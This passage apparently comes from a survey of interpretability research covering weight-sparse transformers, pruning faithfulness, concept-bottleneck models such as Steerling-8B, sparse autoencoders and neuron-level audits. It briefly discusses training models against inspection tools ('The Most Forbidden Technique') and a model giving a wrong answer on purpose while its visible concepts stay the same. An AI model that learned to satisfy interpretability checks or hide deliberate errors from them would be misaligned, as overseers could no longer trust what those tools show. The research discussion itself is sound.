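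The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the first test, they gave both models code with a double-quoted string and found the sparse model's channel for the type of quote. They set this channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted string and used the bridges to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

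The second test used a channel that indicates whether a line began with a word such as "if" or "while" and should therefore end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. When the researchers changed the channel to its value for "while True", the dense model became more likely to output a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

In both cases, a meaningful change in the sparse model had the expected effect on the dense one. This suggests that the two models represent some of the same information, but the dense model could still compute or use it differently. The evidence also covers only two hand-picked channels, so it is unclear how much of a dense model the bridges can explain.

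### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A small circuit can perform a task without being the mechanism that the full model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and tested three tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of them. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was less.

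Drori then invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran," the right answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female names. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, but the pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she," needed about 10. Pruning can therefore partly create a new mechanism through the selection of nodes to remove, instead of uncovering an existing one.

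This also happened with sensible tasks. In the full model, an attention head for choosing pronouns attended back to the person's name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only value channels that were active on names, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing. Reading the circuit therefore wouldn't show how the full model finds the name.

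Another test was to predict the pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two people had different genders in every example used for pruning, so a circuit could match the pronoun to the first name, which is correct, or choose the opposite of the second person's gender, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in same-gender sentences, so it mostly used the correct method. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original examples. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero in same-gender sentences.

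Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values (mean ablation). Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes even for the simple pronoun task. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs. A commenter on Drori's post suggested removing random or deliberately difficult combinations of nodes, so that the search couldn't rely on their errors cancelling out.

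Counting edges can also make a model look simpler than it is. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image-recognition transformers after training and compared circuits that were equally faithful to their models. The pruned models' circuits had about a third or a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but only because fewer weights were left. The dense model's circuits used 15% of its nodes, and the pruned models' circuits used slightly more, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

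Zhang's models learned with dense weights and kept far more of them than Gao's sparsest models, so this result doesn't contradict the benefits of sparse training, but it shows that zero weights alone aren't enough. Drori's replication avoids this problem because it counted nodes and still found smaller circuits for two tasks.

### Can people explain single weights?

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) examines nonzero weights one at a time to find where in ordinary text each one matters, without choosing tasks in advance.

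The method sets a weight to zero and measures how much the model's prediction changes at each token. A language model reads the passages with the largest changes and writes up to 100 short Python conditions that might describe them. For one weight in Gao's model, the best condition was that the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a condition, the program restores the weight only where the condition holds. "Recovery" is the share of the damage that this repairs. It then restores the weight only where the condition doesn't hold, and calls the share repaired "inverse":

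score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.3400, and removing a weight raises it to 2.3420. If restoring the weight only where the condition holds lowers the loss to 2.3404, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the condition doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.3418, inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.8) and one minus inverse (0.9), so it is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as explained if its score is at least 0.75 and its condition holds for no more than half of all tokens. Without the second requirement, a condition that was always true would get a perfect score.

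They checked the chosen conditions on text that the language model hadn't seen. A weight passed the strictest test only if its average score over ten separate samples was reliably high.

| Model | Explained, original text | Explained, one new sample | Explained, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
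| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparse training raised the share of explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. This may be partly because a single weight in a dense model seldom has a large effect, which makes its role hard to detect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test.

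Examining single weights can reveal details that a label for a whole neuron omits. One neuron in Gao's model seems to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 strongest input weights, six matter for these verbs, while three others lower its activation for verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

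These conditions describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can also test only nearby tokens, so they can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best condition scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the eight tokens before it. More expressive conditions might therefore explain more weights. The choice of language model also changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but not the ranking of the four models.

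Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as explained, and correctly conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models are explained. But even in the best model, 85% of the weights that have an effect fail the strictest test.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Drori published code that trains weight-sparse models about three times as fast as Gao and colleagues' code. The speedup helps people who study small models, but it offsets little of the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty. Other researchers have tried making different parts of the transformer sparse.

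In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active contribute for any token. To test whether the neurons had clear meanings, they had a language model describe each one from examples and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Random guessing would give 50%.

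The circuits were small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability. On 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, though one needed more than the limit of 50. Unlike Gao's circuits, which explain a whole task, each of these explains a single prompt.

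The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the equally good dense model. From 35 models of different widths, Korznikov and colleagues estimated the trade-off as

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. This is encouraging, but the formula comes from tiny models that know only children's stories. The neurons also have dense connections, so clear labels for them don't make the weights between them readable.

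Sparse activations are easier to turn into speed than sparse weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU programs that skip inactive neurons in the MLP layers during training and inference. Its aim is efficiency, and similar programs could reduce the computation needed for models such as Korznikov's, though they don't solve the problem of scattered nonzero weights.

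Attention can also be made sparse after a model has been trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate between every pair of tokens in each attention head. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to a chosen target. In OLMo-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, only 0.44% of the attention connections remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In the paper's tests, the circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites a trained model's weights as products of sparse matrices.

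Draye and colleagues' method works on far larger models than sparse training from scratch has reached, because it doesn't repeat the original training. It makes only the attention between tokens sparse. This makes it easier to see which earlier tokens affect the current one, but the weights that determine what information passes between them are still dense.

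## Language models with a layer of named concepts

The designers of a concept model choose a list of human concepts before training, and the model must make its predictions through units tied to those concepts. In a weight-sparse transformer, by contrast, researchers have to work out what each unit represents after training. A concept model's weights stay dense, but if the method works, it supplies the labels that Wentworth considered the hardest part of interpreting any model.

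### The original bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues trained a network to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. The network first estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten numbers alone, whereas an ordinary network would predict the grade directly from the image. The training data include the correct features and grade for each x-ray, so one loss penalises wrong features and another penalises wrong grades.

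Suppose the last step computes the grade as a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.5 for narrowing and 0.3 for bone spurs. If the network estimates narrowing at 3 and spurs at 1, they add 1.5 and 0.3 to the grade. A radiologist who thinks the narrowing is 1 can change that estimate, which lowers the grade by 1. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that bottlenecks usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and that such corrections can recover some of the loss.

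### Leakage

The main known fault of these models is leakage, where a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a photograph shows a man. Its unit for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps predict "male".

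Leakage can occur even when a concept looks accurate. Suppose a model gives "young" a value of 0.9 for young men, 0.8 for young women, 0.2 for older men and 0.1 for older women. Rounding these values gives the correct age group for everyone, but the exact values also reveal each person's sex. Training encourages this if sex helps predict the final answer, because the loss for that answer doesn't depend on how the information gets through. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would remove the information about sex in this example, but a model with thousands of concepts could still leak information through which ones it turns on.

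*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage with mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

leakage of a concept = I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)

If half the people in each age group are men, true age gives 0 bits of information about sex. The predicted values above reveal sex completely, which takes 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit. A second score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, to check whether one predicted concept reveals more about another than the true ones do. A more direct test is to train two simple classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the predicted ones. If the second does better, the predictions must contain extra information. These estimates aren't very stable, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*,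 found that the choice of classifier affects them.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept architectures and found average leakage about the answer of 0.052 to 0.108 for three of them and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so information about the answer does not have to pass through the concept units.

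### Labelling a trillion tokens

A language model needs many more concepts than the ten clinical features that are enough for a knee, because text can be about anything. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model with a much larger concept layer. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has eight billion parameters, was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and uses about 33,000 named "known" concepts and about 100,000 "discovered" ones that it learned on its own.

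The technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made its list of concepts. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, and a language model named the groups. Removing incoherent groups and near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

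To check the names, the researchers showed people the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent or noisy. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words. The machine's names were about as good as those written by other people, averaging 3.98 out of 5 compared with 3.50.

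Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text. It writes one block of 64 tokens at a time, starting with all of them hidden and revealing them in any order. One reason for using a diffusion model is that it learns to process hidden tokens during training, so a program can estimate how much each word of a prompt mattered by comparing it with a hidden token.

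### Adding up a prediction

The transformer itself works much as usual and produces a vector h for each token. Before converting h into token scores, Steerling-8B splits it into three parts:

h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which says how strongly it is present, and an embedding, which is a learned vector. The known part is the sum of all the known embeddings, each multiplied by its activation, and the discovered part works the same way. The residual is whatever these two leave out. The last step is linear, so the score of an output token y is also a sum:

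score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ and Kᵢ are the activation and embedding of a known concept, uⱼ and Uⱼ are those of a discovered one, ε is the residual, and W_y is the output vector for the token. Suppose the model is scoring the word "lease", and the concept "tenant-landlord legal relations" has an activation of 0.9. If the dot product of the concept's embedding and the word's output vector is 3, the concept adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the score. If the other known concepts add 0.2, the discovered ones −0.3 and the residual 0.4, the total score is 3. Setting the first concept's activation to zero, with everything else fixed, would lower the score to 0.3.

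The three parts always add up exactly to the h that the transformer produced, because the residual is defined as the difference between h and the concepts. Any list of directions would split an ordinary transformer's vectors just as exactly if a residual held whatever was left over. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the activations match the names.

One training loss compares the known concepts with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model only has to detect a concept somewhere in the passage. If its activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the chance that the concept appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. Another loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss, and a third penalizes overlap between the two groups. The program also blanks out part of the residual at random so that the model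 doesn't depend on it too heavily.

### How much goes through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues use the absolute values of the three parts to measure the share of a prediction that passes through the concepts. In the "lease" example, the known concepts contribute 2.9, the discovered ones 0.3 and the residual 0.4, so the concepts' share is 3.2 / 3.6, or 89%. For Steerling-8B, the average share was 85.1% after the main training, 87.6% after a second stage on better data, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

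This share combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts that someone named in advance. Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important. If the known concepts add 4, the discovered ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 0.5, the concepts' share is 93%, but the residual supplies a third of the final score of 1.5.

Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is better evidence that the model relies mostly on the concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual. Madsen and colleagues later added one because smaller test models without it performed noticeably worse. So 130,000 concepts couldn't express everything useful, at least with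 this training.

The discovered concepts need names after training, just like the features in post-hoc interpretability. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* argues that a model's activations can be split along infinitely many directions and that nothing makes one split the true one. It makes this argument against post-hoc methods, but the labels don't determine the right split for the discovered concepts either.

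### What the concepts cost

The technical report compares the finished base model with other open models of similar size on seven benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. The compute estimates below come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a shorter post with the same title as the report.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
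|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0% |

Guide Labs describes this result as within about 10% of the other models on average, which is roughly right, but the average includes two weak models from 2023. LLaDA, the most similar model because it also uses diffusion, scored ten points higher with about twice the compute. After instruction training, the gap was 21 points, on a slightly different set of tests. All the models in the table are far behind the best models of late 2026.

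The gap can't be attributed to the concept layer alone, because training had other problems. Madsen and colleagues hid too many tokens late in the main run, which hurt the model's general knowledge, and their data contained little mathematics or code. For a fairer test, they trained the same models with and without concepts, using both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, with training budgets that spanned three orders of magnitude. They concluded that concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

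The results show no sign of a growing penalty, but calling it "fixed" is generous. In the fitted curves, loss falls faster with compute for the models with concepts. If the curves held with unlimited compute, these models would end up better than the ones without. The researchers don't believe this either, because the list of concepts has the same length for every model and so hurts the smallest ones most. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Because this distorts the small models' results, it is hard to say how large the penalty is at eight billion parameters.

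### Does readability improve with scale?

The report's most surprising claim, based on four measures, is that larger models became easier to understand. The table compares Steerling-8B's results with the researchers' predictions from the smaller models' training compute.

| Measure | Better when | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
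| Overlap between known and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the prediction passing through concepts | Higher | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

For the last measure, a program finds the tokens whose scores a concept's embedding raises most, and a language model rates how well they fit the concept's name. All four measures improved with compute in both families of models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that detection and overlap depend mostly on the number of parameters, while the match with names depends mostly on the amount of data.

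The trends are noisier than they appear in the summary. Compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation among the small models. The measured overlap of 1.55 was better than predicted from compute, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula, which used parameters and data separately and fitted the small models better. Overlap also rose sharply near the end of the main training run, and instruction training raised it again to 2.86. In the earlier tests by Ismail and colleagues, concept-detection accuracy had stayed flat as models grew.

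The bigger problem is that none of the four measures tests for leakage, in which a concept unit carries information beyond its named concept. Madsen and colleagues recognize this danger and give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. To prevent it, they often replaced the model's own activations with the true labels during training, since a label has no extra decimal places that could hold other information. But they phased this out by the end of training because the finished model has to work without labels. Training on the ordinary language loss could then put extra information into the concept units. Training also directly rewarded the first three measures, so their improvement mainly shows that larger models are better at what they were trained to do.

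The labels themselves are approximate. A language model gave the labels that the annotator had assigned to new passages an average rating of 2.94 out of 5, so a unit that reproduced the labels perfectly would also reproduce the annotator's mistakes.

### Training a model to look readable

simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a collection of short posts on LessWrong, objected to the whole approach. Training units to match labels, simulus argued, is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools that people use to inspect it. The model may learn to satisfy the tool without changing what the tool was meant to reveal. Here, the concepts could light up in the right places without having any causal effect on the model's decisions.

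Guide Labs answers that the concepts affect the output by design. The concept activations feed the output through a fixed sum, so anyone can calculate beforehand how much changing one will change the scores. This is a good answer to the claim that the concepts might do nothing. It doesn't show that a unit's activation represents only the concept it is named after, which the technical report treats as a separate question. For example, a "sports" unit that also encodes gender would still change the scores by the calculated amount.

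The company also points to steering, which means turning a concept up or down while the model writes. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, with a language model as the judge. Steering raised the average score for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783, but lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. In one example, the model continued the opening "Things to know before you start" with advice about installing computer games, and adding a concept changed the subject.

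The technical report gives a less flattering comparison with simply asking for the concept in the prompt. Both scores run from 0 to 2.

| Version and method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After main training, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

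Steering produced more of the concept than the prompt did, but the text was worse. After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. The researchers partly fixed this in the second stage by training the model to respond to an injected concept and to use words typical of it. This makes steering more useful but weaker as evidence about the model's normal behaviour, because the model has learned a special response to being steered. The method also adds the concept's embedding to vectors inside the dense transformer, well before the concept layer, so its success doesn't show that editing the concept units alone would work.

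When the researchers suppressed the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its embedding, words about publishing became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The embedding had been making those unrelated words less likely, which is hard to guess from its name. The researchers now block this side effect when they suppress a concept.

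### An outside test

Nearly all the published measurements come from Guide Labs. One exception is *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), in which Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether editing concepts could correct medical mistakes. They gave the February model 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or an emergency. The model detected the hazard in 51 of the 144. For each case, they then changed the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard.

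On the 132 hazards written by a physician, the best setting of these concepts corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed but made 25 of its 47 correct answers wrong. Random concepts did about as well, correcting 26 misses and making 29 correct answers wrong. The best setting also turned the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model less likely to detect a hazard. These results suggest that the edits mostly disturbed the model at random.

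The test covers only one task, a program judged the answers by looking for keywords, and the model hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues replaced values in the concept layer, while Nguyen's method also acts on earlier layers. A few active concepts can account for most of a prediction, so Basu and colleagues' finding that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01 doesn't support their conclusion that concepts contribute almost nothing. With 33,732 concepts, the remaining 0.08% is about 27, close to the maximum of 32 known concepts that the model uses for any token. Still, the test provides no evidence that editing named concepts can fix the model's medical judgement.

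### What happens before the concepts

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows that the model runs its attention and MLP layers first, as in any transformer, and the concept step last. A reader can see which concepts raised a word's score, but the earlier dense layers determine which concepts are active and how strongly. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim the entire model is understandable to humans.

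The model can also identify training passages that resemble its output. This helps to check where a statement might have come from, but the report stresses that similarity does not show that a passage caused the output. The release post had made a stronger claim, referring to the training data that "drove the output".

A layer of named concepts is enough for some purposes. If a chatbot brings up religion in a conversation about cooking, someone could look for the concept responsible and turn it down. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes handling harmful answers this way, by finding the concepts behind them and suppressing those concepts without further training.

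A layer of named concepts is less useful for explaining how the model reached an answer. About 33,600 of the known concepts describe subject matter, about 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only eight concern alignment. Suppose the model has to complete "17 × 24 =". A concept such as "multiplication" could explain why the next token is a number, but the multiplication happens in the dense layers. If the model wrote 406 instead of 408, whether by mistake or on purpose, the list of active concepts might be the same.

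## Explaining or converting ordinary transformers after training

Steerling-8B does its arithmetic in dense layers, so explaining why it wrote 406 instead of 408 requires the same methods used on ordinary transformers. These methods have a big practical advantage over readable architectures because they work on the strongest models in use without making them less capable, but every explanation leaves something out. In autumn 2026, however, several researchers argued that ordinary transformers are much easier to read than most of the field had believed.

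### Sparse autoencoders and their error terms

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find features in ordinary networks before anyone suggested using them to label gates. An autoencoder takes a vector x from one point in the model and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The list f records how active each feature is, and each column of D is one feature's direction. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one token.

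The error term, x − x̂, is the part of x that the features miss. Suppose x is (3, 1) and the only active feature gives x̂ = (2.8, 0). The error is (0.2, 1), and its squared length is about 10% of x's, so the features seem to explain 90% of the vector. But a later layer might use only the second number, which the features leave out entirely.

A better test is to put x̂ back into the model in place of x and see how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate is for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a computation through the whole model takes several autoencoders.

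Some common statistics make this damage look small. Suppose the loss is 2.0 without the autoencoder, 2.4 with it, and 10 when the vector is set to zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0), or 95%, of the loss, even though a much smaller model might also reach 2.4. In a reply to Bushnaq, the researcher leogao agreed that such percentages are misleading and preferred to measure the damage in compute.

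Claflin notes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders still produce features with several meanings, even when they reconstruct activations accurately. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs try to show how the model got from one active feature to the next, which a list of active features doesn't explain. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so their features can stand in for the layer's computation. For a single prompt, a program then estimates how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output, and draws the largest contributions as arrows. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

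*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Anthropic used this method to study ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that the model used some of the same features for simple sentences translated into several languages. They say the method reveals only part of what happens on these prompts. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show what the model will do with a different one.

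Even a good graph takes skill to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

This search for features rests on the belief that single neurons are too muddled to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mistaken. Cammarata had helped produce some of the original evidence for it.

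That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

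Cammarata blames the confusing last layer on the network's architecture and on weak tools for studying it. With newer architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of its neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

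This differs from the toy models of 2022, which represented five unrelated features in two dimensions. One possible reason is that the toy models were trained to reconstruct every feature, while a network that only classifies images can drop distinctions it has no room for. The toy models prove that superposition is possible but don't show how common it is.

Language models matter more here. Cammarata cites two discouraging results from 2023. In one study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, gives these estimates:

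| What a neuron pole does | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

A "pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many modern neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two poles may mean different things. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

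The three studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have changed. The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts the results as related. But a reader who knows only the label "do it yourself", and not how the neuron developed, would not expect the neuron to respond to "iy".

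Automated audits make mistakes in both directions. One tool assigned several unrelated functions to a neuron for the Titanic because it analyzed only the words before each activation. Often the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. The neuron also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so the number of functions depends on how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

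### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

Goodfire published a more technical study the next month. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Each neuron computes

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

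where g and u are learned vectors and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)) works much like a smooth ReLU. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −7.9, so the neuron subtracts 7.9w. If g · x is −4, the activation is only 0.14 and the neuron does almost nothing.

Tigges and colleagues first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts for every token. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they consider modest. Bushnaq recommends converting such increases into compute. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 2.9% increase is equivalent to training with a little over half the compute. The real exponent may differ, but this "modest" increase could still mean a noticeable loss of ability.

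They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Grouping these connections gave each neuron a small number of "modes", or roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

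AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** Another model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. Putting these estimates in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, for strong activations.
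- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is fairly easy on random text, because someone who knows only that a neuron concerns Colorado can rule out most passages. They might still fail to predict which passages about Colorado activate it. The 73% is also measured relative to the best possible repair. If that repair undid 80% of the damage, the description would undo 58% of it.

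The writing test is more impressive because it uses the description to predict what happens on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. But it can't show that the description is complete. A passage about Colorado could produce the highest recorded activation for the neuron above even if the description never mentioned tornadoes.

### Objections and further evidence

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that the sparsity results came from one model and repeated the test on 23 others, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

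The number of neurons, however, rose about twentyfold over the same range. Someone reading a model's computation has to follow those neurons, even if they are a small share of the total. Goodfire's model needed 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer, which adds up to thousands over a whole model. The large number of neurons doesn't affect the claim that each one is easy to describe.

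testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the researchers had used. A description that works on ordinary documents might fail on the inputs that worry people most. The post suggests testing descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard for any explanation, which is that it should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

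Some of the best support for Goodfire's view comes from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The neuron's output shows the connection, because it adds "John" in both cases and the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description based only on the neuron's activations didn't mention the name.

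Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They identified what a neuron adds with the J-lens, which translates vectors from the middle of a model into words, using average slopes that measure how changes to the vector affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that noisy slopes at some tokens can corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version of the lens that mostly discards those slopes.

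They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. So a reader can understand individual neurons, but has to find and combine many of them.

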